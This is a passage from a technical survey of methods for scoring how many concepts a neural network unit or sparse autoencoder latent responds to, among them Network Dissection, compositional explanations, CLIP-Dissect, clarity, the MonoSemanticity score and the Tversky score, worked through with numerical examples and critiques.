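Merging doesn't help when a unit is too mixed to match any concept. Suppose a unit's 200 activating images are spread evenly over several separate concepts, each with 400 labelled images. With two concepts, each scores 100/500 = 0.2. With eight, each scores 25/575 = 0.043, so all eight pass a cut-off of 0.04 and the count is eight. With ten, each scores 20/580 = 0.034, so none pass and the count is zero. A dead unit also gets a count of zero, as does a unit whose only concept is missing from the list.

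The same effect may explain a result from Bau and colleagues, who applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, replacing each channel with a mixture of all of them. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%. The rotation did not remove any information. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers of a similar network, accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. Network Dissection therefore detects a difference that the dimensions-per-feature figure *D\** misses, since rotation does not change *D\**. But the extra mixing reduces the number of matches, so a simple count of concepts per unit could make the rotated layer look less polysemantic.

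Batch normalisation has a similar effect. It lowered class selectivity in the networks that Morcos and colleagues studied. Bau and colleagues found that it also reduced the number of unique detectors, and they suggest that it lets a network rotate its axes more easily during training.

### Logical combinations of concepts

Mu and Andreas build their logical combinations with AND, OR and NOT, and score each formula by its IoU. For the example unit, "dog OR wheel" covers 500 labelled images, 180 of which activate the unit. Its IoU is 180/520 = 0.35, higher than for any single label. Adding "OR fur" adds at least 200 labelled images but no new activating ones, which lowers the IoU to 0.25 or less. The search therefore leaves out redundant labels without a separate merging step.

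Checking every formula is impractical, since the 1,105 concepts that Mu and Andreas used form about 610,000 pairs joined by OR alone. Mu and Andreas instead use a beam search, which extends each of the ten best formulas by one concept and keeps the ten best results. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that this can miss the best formula, and develops a search that is guaranteed to find it. The number of concepts a unit appears to have can therefore depend on the search as well as on the unit.

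Mu and Andreas applied the method to the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 that classifies scenes. The mean IoU was 0.059 with one concept (ordinary Network Dissection) and 0.099 with up to ten. Some increase is automatic, because the best formula with up to ten concepts cannot score lower than the best single concept. Even at 0.099, most of the mismatch between units and labels remains unexplained.

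A formula with many ORs does not necessarily describe a polysemantic unit. Network Dissection labels unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula reaches 0.17 by adding baseball fields, tennis courts, volleyball courts and similar places, and excluding football fields. The unit seems to detect sports grounds in general, and the formula needs many terms only because the concept list has no entry for sports grounds.

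Mu and Andreas read the formulas of 128 units themselves and judged 40 of them (31%) to be polysemantic. Of the other 88, 50 had concepts with related names, and 10 had a narrowed concept such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The remaining 28 had concepts that look similar but have unrelated names. For example, one unit matches "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", all of which have vertical rails. A program that compared only the meanings of the names would probably have classified these 28 units as polysemantic too, raising the total to 68 units (53%).

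They also tested a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, using concepts that were mostly the presence of particular words or parts of speech. The IoU was still rising when formulas had more than 30 terms, whereas for images it gained little after ten. Because single words are narrow concepts, a unit that responds to one broad topic may need dozens of them, so the longer formulas don't show that the text units are more polysemantic.

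### Avoiding the threshold or the hand-made labels

*CoSy* (2024) notes that Network Dissection and compositional explanations need datasets with pixel-level masks and apply mainly to convolutional units. Two later methods relax these restrictions.

INVERT, which Bykov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only labels for whole images. It scores a concept by the AUROC of the unit's activation, which depends on the full ranking of activations and so requires no threshold.

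A drawback of AUROC is that a rare second concept barely lowers a unit's score for the first. Suppose a unit switches on for all 400 dogs and all 100 wheels in a dataset of 50,000 images, and is otherwise off. Its AUROC for dog is 0.999, against 1 for a pure dog detector, because the wheels are only 100 of the 49,600 images without dogs. IoU for dog separates the two units more clearly, at 0.8 for the mixed unit and 1 for the pure one. AUROC does reveal the mixture if the researcher also checks lower-scoring concepts, since wheel scores 0.996. AUROC is therefore better for counting a unit's labels than for judging from the top label whether the unit is pure.

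CLIP-Dissect, published by Oikarinen and Weng in 2023, removes the need for hand-made labels. The researcher supplies any list of words, and CLIP estimates how well each word fits each probe image. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes these estimates as soft labels. The vocabulary is open, so the researcher can add a new concept by typing its name.

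Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give a formula close to the one that CLIP-Dissect uses. If *c*ᵢ is the fit between a word and image *i*, and *c̄* is the word's average fit over the whole probe dataset, the score is

Σ [log *c*ᵢ − *λ* log *c̄*],

where the sum runs over the unit's activating images. The first term rewards words that fit these images, and the second penalises words that fit everything. The setting *λ* determines the size of the penalty.

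Suppose half of a unit's activating images show dogs and half show wheels. The word "dog" has a fit of 0.9 on the dogs, 0.05 on the wheels and 0.08 on average over the dataset, while "photograph" has a fit of 0.6 on every image. With *λ* = 0, the scores per activating image are −1.55 for "dog" and −0.51 for "photograph", so "photograph" ranks higher even though it doesn't distinguish the unit's images from the rest of the dataset. With *λ* = 1, the scores are 0.98 and 0. The order changes at a *λ* of about 0.5.

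For a unit that fires only on dogs, "dog" would score 2.42 with *λ* = 1. The mixed unit scores much lower because taking logarithms greatly lowers the score for poor fits. In effect, a word scores well only if it suits every activating image, so for a mixed unit a vague word may score higher than either of two accurate ones. To use the score for counting, a researcher again has to choose a cut-off, and also merge the many near-synonyms in an open vocabulary.

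### Starting from the concept

Researchers can also reverse the approach of the scores described so far by starting with a concept and looking for the units that carry it. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) do this by learning a weight for every channel in a layer so that the weighted combination picks out the concept as accurately as possible. They then repeat this with only the *F* channels that have the largest absolute weights.

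In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the best number of channels for marking the pixels that show a concept was about 8 for materials and object parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Fong and Vedaldi conclude that most concepts need several channels and that a channel often helps to encode several concepts. A unit can therefore contribute to a concept even if their overlap is too small to pass an IoU cut-off. But a channel can help to encode a concept without responding to it. For example, a channel that fires for water may have a large negative weight for desert, because its activity is evidence that the picture doesn't show a desert.

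Fong and Vedaldi also changed the IoU for single channels, calculating it only over images that contain the concept, so activity in other images doesn't lower the score. In the dog-and-wheel example, dog would score 110/400 = 0.28 and wheel 70/100 = 0.70. Each score then depends less on what else the unit responds to. They also choose the best channel for a concept on one set of images and report its score on another. This guards against chance matches, which are a risk when testing hundreds of concepts against hundreds of channels.

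The *Feature Monosemanticity Score* applies similar reasoning to sparse autoencoder latents. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (2025), along with a way of training autoencoders so that chosen latents follow labelled concepts, such as toxicity or writing style. According to Filus and Pokuciński's *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026), the score uses the change in a concept classifier's performance when a researcher removes or adds latents.

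Suppose a classifier that sees only one latent detects toxic text with 90% accuracy. If adding other latents raises this to just 91%, the first latent is nearly sufficient. If a classifier that has every latent except this one reaches only 55%, the latent is also nearly indispensable, and the information about toxicity is concentrated in it. If that classifier instead reached 88%, the other latents would carry the information too.

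Concentration and monosemanticity do not always occur together. If an autoencoder has two identical latents that respond only to toxic text, removing one of them changes nothing, although both are monosemantic. A latent that fires for both toxic text and recipes will look like a pure toxicity latent if the test data contain no recipes. Adding and removing latents tests whether a concept has its own latent, but it detects a latent's other concepts only if they appear in the data and cause errors.

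TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) also starts from a concept, but it measures how sensitive a class is to that concept, not how many concepts a unit responds to. A researcher collects examples of a concept such as stripes and fits a linear classifier that separates their activations in a layer from those of random images, which gives a direction in the layer's activation space. TCAV then measures how often a small step in that direction raises the network's output for a class such as zebra. If it does so for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.8. The direction may draw on every unit in the layer. If the researcher rotates the layer and adjusts the later weights to compensate, the direction rotates too and the score stays the same, even if each unit now responds to two features instead of one. Dreyer and colleagues add that TCAV doesn't examine the part of the model that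 the chosen concepts don't cover, which is where a unit's unexpected second meaning would be.

### Two sanity checks for matching scores

A matching score should be higher for the right label than for one that is too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether 18 metrics meet this requirement. They begin with a hypothetical unit that detects pets and six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit fires for the dogs and the cat.

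| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Precision here, as in Gale and colleagues' work, is the share of activating images that have the label, and recall is the share of labelled images that activate the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two names because they treat the label as a prediction of the activation. Precision does not distinguish "pet" from "animal", and recall does not distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat", so only the IoU identifies "pet" as the best match.

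Oikarinen and colleagues generalise this example with two tests. The *missing-label test* removes the label for a unit's correct concept from a random half of the inputs that have it. The *extra-label test* adds the label to random inputs until twice as many have it. Both changes make the label describe the unit less well, so its score should fall. They rescale each metric to run from 0 to 1 and calculate the proportion of units whose score drops by more than 0.001. They ran the tests on vision and language models and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly. A metric passes if the proportion exceeds 90% in every case.

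The table gives the results on real models for IoU, ordinary correlation and the metrics behind several methods in use.

| Metric | Where researchers use it | Missing-label test | Extra-label test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | Network Dissection, compositional explanations | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Correlation | Some simulated-activation scores | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| AUROC of the activation | INVERT | 52.8% | 100.0% | Fail |
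| Log-fit score with penalty | CLIP-Dissect, in a close variant | 95.9% | 58.8% | Borderline |
| Precision | People judging a unit's top images | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fail |

Besides IoU and correlation, the metrics that pass are F1, cosine similarity and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). F1 equals 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU), so it ranks labels in the same order as IoU. The CLIP-Dissect metric is borderline because its result depends on settings such as *λ*.

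Most failures come from rare concepts. When a unit fires on more than 10% of inputs, all the metrics except precision pass the extra-label test on the simulated units. The dog-and-wheel unit from the worked example shows how AUROC fails. If we treat the unit as either on or off, its AUROC for dog is 0.6366 in a dataset of 50,000 images. Removing the label from half of the dogs lowers the AUROC to 0.6360, a drop too small to count, while the IoU falls from 0.22 to 0.16.

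The missing-label test matters most for polysemanticity. Oikarinen and colleagues treat a polysemantic unit as one that responds to concept A OR concept B, so a label that names only A is too narrow. A metric that passes the test will give the label "dog" a lower score for a dog-and-wheel unit than for a dog unit, while a metric that fails can give it almost the same score for both, as AUROC did above. A low score is not enough to identify a polysemantic unit, since a noisy unit or a poorly chosen label would also lower the score.

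The extra-label test casts some doubt on the human ratings of Network Dissection. Raters saw only patches that activated the unit strongly, so they were in effect judging precision. A rater who saw 15 pets would have had little reason to reject the label "animal". Some of the labels counted in the 71% acceptance rate may therefore be too broad.

The sampling method can also make a good metric fail. Correlation passes when the sample represents the whole dataset, but fails when half the sample consists of the unit's strongest inputs. In the second case, the proportion in the extra-label test falls to 60.3% on real models. Bills and colleagues used this kind of sample to evaluate GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons. Huang and colleagues later found that some of the explanations with very high scores had fairly low F1 scores.

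Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the metrics on units whose concept they knew, such as the output units of a classifier. They scored every pairing of a unit with a concept and measured how reliably the correct pairings ranked above the others, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0. Correlation reached 0.88, IoU 0.81, INVERT's AUROC 0.76 and precision 0.67. IoU probably scored lower than correlation partly because it reduces activations to on and off. However, output units may differ from those in the middle of a network. Each also has only one intended concept, so this comparison does not test how well a metric handles mixed units.

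Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passes them, but Oikarinen and colleagues found that it is very sensitive to a unit's average activation.

### What the concept list has to be like

The number of labels that match a unit equals its number of concepts only if the list of labels is complete, its entries are distinct, and they are as specific as the researcher intends. A metric cannot correct for a list that fails any of these conditions, even if the metric passes every test.

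An incomplete list can make the count too low or too high. If the list in the worked example had no entry for wheels, the unit would match only dog, fur and animal, and after merging it would look monosemantic. For the vertical-rails unit, the count is too high because a missing entry makes one visual pattern look like three unrelated objects. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit with an understandable concept will score poorly if Broden lacks that concept. In one of their examples, people described a unit as detecting horizontal lines, but the best available label was "crosswalk".

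Broden's labels can overlap, even though Bau and colleagues combined synonyms and excluded 29 overly general terms, such as "machine" for "car". A pixel on a black cat's leg carries the labels "cat", "leg" and "black", so a unit that responds only to the legs of black cats could match all three. The merging procedure removes much of this overlap when one label clearly fits best. It works less well when the labels fit about equally, because the shared images go to whichever label happens to come first, which may leave the others with too few to pass the cut-off.

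The right level of detail depends on what the researcher wants to count as one concept. Broden's labels leave out positions such as "left" and "top", which suits the dog-head detector for the same reason class labels do.

The list's level of detail also affects the concept count differently under each metric. Suppose a unit switches on for all 400 dogs in a dataset of 50,000 images and for nothing else, and the list has no entry for "dog" but has 40 breeds with 10 images each. Each breed has an IoU of 10/400 = 0.025, so the unit has no concepts at an IoU cut-off of 0.04. Each breed also has an AUROC of 0.996, so the unit has 40 concepts at any ordinary AUROC cut-off. If the list instead had 20 breeds with 20 images each, the IoU would be 0.05 and both methods would count 20 concepts. An open vocabulary could supply the missing word "dog", but it would also supply "puppy", "hound" and "pet",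 and someone would still have to decide which to count separately.

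## Scores from the similarity of activating inputs

A researcher can score a unit's polysemanticity without a concept list by comparing the embeddings of the inputs that activate it. The training of the encoder that produces these embeddings then determines which inputs count as one concept.

### Clarity

Dreyer and colleagues propose *clarity*, the average cosine similarity over all pairs of a unit's activating inputs. They select the images that activate the unit most and crop each one to the part that contributed to the activation. Without cropping, two photographs of dogs on lawns would look alike partly because of the grass.

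For *n* inputs whose embeddings *u*ᵢ have length 1,

clarity = Σ *u*ᵢ · *u*ⱼ / (*n*(*n* − 1)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different inputs. There is a faster way to calculate it. The squared length of the sum of all the embeddings, ‖Σ*u*ᵢ‖², contains every product *u*ᵢ · *u*ⱼ, including the *n* products of an embedding with itself, which each equal 1. Subtracting those leaves the sum over pairs:

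clarity = (‖Σ*u*ᵢ‖² − *n*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

This takes one pass through the inputs. It also shows that clarity ranges from −1/(*n* − 1), when the embeddings sum to zero, to 1, when they are all identical.

Suppose a unit's ten activating inputs are six dog faces and four wheels, with a similarity of 0.8 within each group and 0.1 between groups. The dog faces form 15 pairs, the wheels form 6, and 24 pairs contain one of each. Clarity is (21 × 0.8 + 24 × 0.1)/45 = 0.427. The fast form gives the same value, since the squared length of the sum is 10 + 2 × 19.2 = 48.4 and (48.4 − 10)/90 = 0.427.

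A unit that responds to one loose concept, such as cluttered rooms, would get the same score as the dog-and-wheel unit if every pair of its inputs had a similarity of 0.427. None of the dog-and-wheel unit's pairs has a similarity near 0.427, but the average doesn't show this. Dreyer and colleagues' separate polysemanticity measure splits the inputs into two groups and compares them.

Clarity depends on the effective number of concepts. If *w* is the similarity within groups and *b* the similarity between them, clarity equals *b* + (*w* − *b*)*q*, where *q* is the probability that two different activating inputs belong to the same group. With many inputs, *q* approaches the sum of the squared group shares, which is 1 divided by the effective number. With the similarities above, two equally common concepts would give a clarity of about 0.45, four would give 0.275 and ten would give 0.17. A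 researcher would need to know *w* and *b*, which vary from unit to unit, to calculate the effective number of concepts from clarity.

Low clarity is not enough to call a unit polysemantic, because a unit that responds to one broad concept can also score low. Suppose an animal unit fires equally for cats, trout and parrots, and pairs from different species have a similarity of 0.3 because all are animals. Its clarity is about 0.3 + 0.5/3 = 0.47, almost the same as the 0.45 of a unit that fires equally for cats and cars. Dreyer and colleagues would not necessarily regard this as an error, because they designed clarity to measure how easily a person can grasp the common theme of the examples, and they expect abstract concepts to score low.

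The many-appearances unit does better if the encoder gives left-facing and right-facing dog heads similar embeddings, and no one has to supply a label that covers both. A diffuse unit's top inputs are close to a random sample, so its clarity is close to the average similarity between pairs of images in the dataset.

### The MonoSemanticity score

Clarity uses a fixed number of activating inputs, but no single number suits every unit. If a probe dataset contains ten images of koalas and 2,000 of dogs, the top 30 images for a perfect koala detector include 20 without a koala, while the top 30 for a dog detector may cover only one breed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) avoid choosing a number by using every image in the dataset, weighted by how strongly it activates the unit.

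They first rescale the unit's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Each pair of images then gets a weight equal to the product of its two rescaled activations, *a*ₙ*a*ₘ. The MonoSemanticity score is the weighted average of the pairs' cosine similarities, *s*ₙₘ:

MS = Σ *a*ₙ*a*ₘ*s*ₙₘ / Σ *a*ₙ*a*ₘ.

Suppose three images have rescaled activations of 1, 0.5 and 0.1. The first two show koalas and have a similarity of 0.9. The third is unrelated and has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. The weights of the three pairs are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, so the score is (0.45 + 0.01 + 0.005)/0.65 = 0.72. An unweighted average would give 0.37. Clarity is the special case in which the top images have a weight of 1 and all the others have a weight of 0.

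The score has two versions with different denominators. The formula in the paper's 2025 preprint divides by *N*(*N* − 1), the number of ordered pairs in a dataset of *N* images, while the other version divides by the sum of the weights. The preprint's version mostly measures how often a unit fires. If a unit fires fully on 10 of 1,000 images, and those ten have a pairwise similarity of 0.9, the preprint's formula gives 90 × 0.9/999,000 = 0.00008, while dividing by the sum of the weights gives 0.9.

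The published paper's formula divides by the weights. The preprint's results must have come from the same formula, because they include latents with a score of 1.00. The preprint's own formula could produce that score only if every image in the dataset activated the latent fully and all of them had the same embedding. *MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a pairwise algorithm that also divides by the weights, and credits it to Pach and colleagues. Scores computed from the preprint's equation are therefore not comparable with the reported ones.

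Comparing every pair is slow, since 50,000 images form about 1.25 billion pairs. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues show that the method behind clarity's fast form works with weights as well:

MS = (‖Σ*a*ₙ*u*ₙ‖² − Σ*a*ₙ²) / ((Σ*a*ₙ)² − Σ*a*ₙ²).

On 65,536 images, this took 1.2 seconds, compared with 1,516 seconds for the pairwise version, and gave the same result. That is fast enough to include the score in a training objective. When Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues rewarded an autoencoder of CLIP embeddings for high scores, its average score on the Open Images dataset rose from 0.361 to 0.514, while the share of variance it reconstructed barely changed (0.786 to 0.781). *Class purity*, the share of a latent's activating images that belong to its most common class, also rose across the autoencoders they trained, in one case from 0.152 to 0.723. Purity depends on labels, not embeddings, so this is some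 evidence that the score tracks meaning. But a latent can also improve on both measures by activating on fewer images.

The weights give a unit's weaker activations little influence. A pair of images with rescaled activations of 0.2 each has a weight of only 0.04, so a latent can score well even if its weaker activations are mixed. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues show a latent whose strongest activations were for polar bears and ice, but whose weaker ones included sports and food. It still ranked 426th by score among the autoencoder's 8,192 latents, in the top 6%. This weighting suits researchers who regard weak activations as noise, but not those who accept the evidence from La Rosa and colleagues that weak activations often carry specific content.

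### Neurons against latents

Pach and colleagues used the score to compare the neurons of CLIP's image model with the latents of sparse autoencoders trained on them. They computed it on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, with DINOv2 as the encoder. The best original neuron in each of the five layers they tested scored 0.01, while the best latents scored between 0.57 and 1.00. In their user study, people's judgments of which of two units was more focused mostly matched the score.

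The table gives results for the last layer and for Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested groups of latents so that each smaller group can reconstruct the input on its own. Width is the number of latents per original neuron. The average number of images that activate a latent is calculated from the preprint's figures for the number of latents active per image.

| Units | Number of units | Activating images per unit | Lowest score | Mean score | Highest score |
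|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 768 | Nearly all | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Latents, width 1 | 768 | 1,302 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| Latents, width 4 | 3,072 | 322 | −0.03 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| Latents, width 16 | 12,288 | 82 | −0.07 | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Latents, width 64 | 49,152 | 23 | −0.12 | 0.13 | 1.00 |

The typical latent scores far lower than the best one. The mean score peaks at width 4, then falls, and is lower at width 64 than at width 1. The preprint points out that the number of latents above any given score still rises with width, because the total number of latents grows so much.

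Both sides of this comparison are open to doubt. The original neurons may score low because they are active for every image, whatever their strongest activations represent. For example, a neuron might fire fully on ten koala images out of 1,000 and have a constant resting activation for the other 990. Each pair of koala images has a similarity of 0.9, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.0135, the average score of CLIP's original neurons. One further image has the lowest activation, which keeps the resting level above zero after rescaling, and its effect is otherwise negligible.

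| Resting level, as a share of the maximum | MonoSemanticity score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.014 |

The ten strongest images are the same koalas in every row, so clarity would be 0.9 throughout. The MonoSemanticity score collapses because the other 990 images form almost half a million pairs, which together outweigh the 45 koala pairs even when each has a tiny weight. CLIP's original neurons can take positive or negative values, so rescaling is likely to put the typical image well above zero, as in the bottom row. Dividing by the range cancels out of the score, so only the choice of zero point matters. The effective number of concepts had the same problem with a unit's resting level.

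The reported scores are what one would expect if the score is close to the average similarity of two images drawn at random. With DINOv2 as the encoder, the original neurons average 0.0135 in every layer, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004. With CLIP as the encoder, the averages lie between 0.4805 and 0.4840 across all the layers tested, both for these neurons and for those of SigLIP, a different vision-language model. Such close agreement would be a strange coincidence if the score reflected what the images that activate each neuron most strongly have in common.

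The gap between 0.01 and 1.00 is therefore a poor measure of how much more monosemantic the latents are. They may well be more monosemantic, as the separability scores of Fereidouni and colleagues also suggest. A fairer test would compare the clarity of both kinds of unit on their top 16 images, or subtract each neuron's resting level before weighting. The published claim that about 90% of the latents at width 1 beat the original neurons means roughly only that the latents' activating images are more alike than random images are.

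A latent that rarely fires can get a very high score from almost no evidence. If only two images activate it, only one pair has any weight, and the score equals that pair's similarity. Two near-identical photographs would give 1.00. They would also activate mostly the same latents, whatever those latents represent, because the autoencoder receives almost the same input for both. At width 64, the average latent fires on only 23 images, so some probably fire on just two or three. The highest score at this width is 1.00 for every layer and both types of autoencoder.

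The lowest scores are firmer evidence that the score sometimes depends on few images. Clarity cannot fall below −1/(*n* − 1), and the same limit holds for the MonoSemanticity score if *n* is the effective number of activating images, (Σ*a*ₙ)²/Σ*a*ₙ². A score of −0.12 requires *n* to be at most about 9, so at least one latent in the table's last row depends on the equivalent of fewer than ten images out of 50,000. This doesn't prove that the latents scoring 1.00 activate as rarely, but it does show that the same autoencoder contains latents that do, and that they count towards the results.

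Rare latents could also contribute to the fall in the mean. In the algorithm that Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues reproduce, a latent with fewer than two activating images scores 0 because it has no pairs to compare. Having more of these latents lowers a wide autoencoder's mean, even if each one would look monosemantic on a larger dataset. Many of the extra latents may instead be polysemantic. Reporting the effective number of activating images beside each score, and leaving out latents below a minimum number, would help separate the two explanations.

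Firing rates also make the effect of sparsity harder to interpret. In their preprint, Pach and colleagues varied *K*, the number of latents an autoencoder may use per image, and reported a mean score of 0.37 with *K* = 1 and 0.07 with *K* = 50. The sparser autoencoder reconstructed only 31% of the variance, compared with 75% for the other. Its latents may represent cleaner concepts, but each also fires on less than a fiftieth as many images, so there are fewer unrelated images to lower its score.

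### How the encoder changes the score

The same units can score very differently with different encoders. At width 4 in the last layer, the mean MonoSemanticity score of the Matryoshka latents is 0.23 with DINOv2 and 0.62 with CLIP. Filus and Pokuciński attribute such differences to *anisotropy*, the tendency of an encoder's embeddings to point in similar directions whatever the input.

The average cosine similarity between embeddings of images from Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, was 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for the vision-language model BLIP2, and 0.07 for DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. MonoSemanticity scores followed the same order, with CLIP highest and DINOv3 lowest. In the dog-and-wheel example, raising the similarity between the two groups from 0.1 to 0.52 would raise clarity from 0.427 to 0.65, even with no change in the unit.

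Rescaling the scores solves part of this problem. If *b* is the score that random images would get, (MS − *b*)/(1 − *b*) is 0 for random images and 1 for identical ones. The original neurons seem to score close to random images, so their scores give a rough *b* of 0.0135 for DINOv2 and 0.48 for CLIP. The means of 0.23 and 0.62 then become 0.22 and 0.27, which removes most of the difference. Rescaling doesn't change the order of units for any one encoder. Anisotropy is therefore a serious objection to comparing raw scores across encoders, but a weaker one to ranking the latents of one autoencoder.

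Rescaling cannot correct for an encoder that groups inputs differently from the people using the score. CLIP learned from captions, so it may place a photograph and a drawing of a dog closer together than DINOv2 does. A latent that fires for both would then look more monosemantic with CLIP. Embedding whole images also causes problems for units that detect small parts. A wheel detector may fire for lorries, prams and wheelbarrows, whose embeddings mostly reflect the rest of the picture. Clarity reduces this problem by cropping, but Pach and colleagues compare embeddings of full images.

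### Comparing images by their active latents

Filus and Pokuciński propose removing the encoder. Their Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS) describes each image by the set of autoencoder latents it activates, and compares those sets. The score is named after the psychologist Amos Tversky, who proposed in 1977 that people judge similarity by weighing the features two things share against those only one has.

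Filus and Pokuciński score a latent by averaging the similarity of up to 1,000 random pairs of images that activate it. The similarity of two images is the intersection over union (IoU) of their sets of active latents. A latent counts as active for an image if its activation exceeds its mean activation over the training data.

Suppose a latent fires for wings. Two bird photographs activate the latents {wings, beak, feathers, sky} and {wings, beak, feathers, branch}. They share three of five distinct latents, so their similarity is 0.6. An aeroplane photograph activates {wings, engine, runway, sky}. It shares two of six distinct latents with the first bird photograph, so their similarity is 0.33. A latent that fires for both birds and aeroplanes will therefore score lower than one that fires only for birds.

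Filus and Pokuciński trained 18 autoencoders on each of three models, varying the width, the type and the value of *K*. They calculated the rank correlation between TMS and the MonoSemanticity score across the latents of each autoencoder, using the model that supplied the training data as the encoder. The table gives the range of correlations for each value of *K*.

| Model | *K* = 10 | *K* = 32 | *K* = 64 |
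|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.50 to 0.88 | 0.78 to 0.93 | 0.77 to 0.89 |
| CLIP | 0.22 to 0.54 | 0.58 to 0.77 | 0.78 to 0.90 |
| BLIP2 | 0.62 to 0.81 | 0.68 to 0.79 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

They link the more variable results for CLIP to its anisotropy, but the quality of the autoencoders is at least as plausible an explanation. CLIP's anisotropy is the same in every column, while its correlations rise from as low as 0.22 to as high as 0.90. A simple classifier reached 90% accuracy on Mini-ImageNet from CLIP's own embeddings, but only 56% to 72% from the latents with *K* = 10. An autoencoder that has lost this much information may poorly reflect which images are alike.

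The high correlations also result partly from how autoencoders work. An autoencoder's latents reconstruct the model's embeddings, so two images with the same active latents, at similar strengths, will have similar reconstructions and, if the autoencoder is accurate, similar embeddings. As a second check, Filus and Pokuciński report a correlation of between −0.45 and −0.94 between TMS and the variance of the embeddings among a latent's activating images. This is not independent evidence either, because for embeddings of length 1, that variance is 1 minus the squared length of their mean, and that squared length determines clarity.

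Two latents trained on DINOv3 both had MonoSemanticity scores of about 0.3. One fired for islands and musical instruments, and the other for animals, textures, boats and food. Their TMS values were 0.12 and 0.05, which matches the impression that the second is more mixed, while their MonoSemanticity scores put them in the opposite order.

Filus and Pokuciński also tested whether autoencoders with higher average scores make it easier to delete a concept. They removed the latents that a classifier relied on most for a class and measured the fall in its accuracy for that class. When they removed four latents from each CLIP autoencoder, the fall correlated at 0.86 with TMS and 0.65 with the MonoSemanticity score. For DINOv3, the correlation was slightly higher for the MonoSemanticity score, at 0.89 against 0.88. Each figure comes from only 18 autoencoders that differ in *K*. With a smaller *K*,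 each latent carries more of the information about an image, so removing a few would reduce accuracy more even if the latents were no purer.

*K* also affects TMS directly. Any two images that activate a latent have at least that latent in common, so the lowest possible similarity is 1/19 = 0.053 when each image has ten active latents and 1/127 = 0.008 when each has 64. This difference of 0.045 is large compared with the average TMS of 0.084 for one autoencoder with *K* = 32. It may account for some of the higher scores that Filus and Pokuciński found for one type of autoencoder at *K* = 10.

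TMS measures similarity with the autoencoder's latents instead of the encoder's embeddings, so it works only if the other latents describe the image well. Suppose an autoencoder has three latents, and each mixes two concepts: beaks with wheels, feathers with headlights, and nests with roads. If every bird photograph and every car photograph activates all three, every pair of images has a similarity of 1, and each latent gets a perfect score although it responds to two unrelated things. Good reconstruction offers some protection against this, because an autoencoder that could distinguish birds from cars only by the strength of the activations would reconstruct its input badly. Filus and Pokuciński suggest using the variance of the embeddings to check for latents that fire together for no good reason, but this check requires the encoder again.

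The opposite error, a low TMS for a monosemantic latent, can occur even in a good autoencoder. A latent that responds only to the colour red fires for apples, fire engines and scarves, which have few other latents in common, so its TMS will be low. Filus and Pokuciński state the assumption behind the score, which is that images that share a concept tend to share its context too, as wings appear with beaks and feathers. This is reasonable for many objects but much less so for colours, textures and other properties that occur in any setting. Splitting one concept among several interchangeable latents would also lower the score, because two pictures of the same thing might activate different latents.

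TMS also depends on the latents being sparse, so it cannot show whether they are more monosemantic than the original neurons. If each of a model's neurons exceeded its mean for half of all images, independently of the others, two random images would share about a quarter of the neurons and together activate about three-quarters, for a similarity of 0.33. Neurons with no meaningful pattern would therefore score about four times as high as the average latent in the autoencoder with a TMS of 0.084.

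## Grouping a unit's activating inputs and counting the groups

Clarity gives the dog-and-wheel unit and the cluttered-rooms unit the same score, 0.427. Several methods can distinguish such units because they sort a unit's activating inputs into groups before computing a score. A researcher using one must choose which vector represents each input, how many groups to allow, and how to turn the groups into a score.

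Most of these methods use *k-means*, which divides vectors into a number of groups, *k*, that the researcher sets in advance. It starts with *k* centres, assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. It always returns *k* groups, even if the inputs really form one group or ten. The main alternative, *agglomerative clustering*, starts with every input in its own group and keeps merging the two closest groups until all the groups are further apart than a set distance.

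### What represents each input

SemanticLens groups the encoder's embeddings, the same vectors it uses to measure clarity, so it can put inputs that activate a unit for the same reason into different groups. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the image classifier ResNet50. One unit seems to respond to triangular shapes, which appear in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP's embeddings separate the dogs from the windmills, so the unit looks polysemantic although it apparently detects a single shape.

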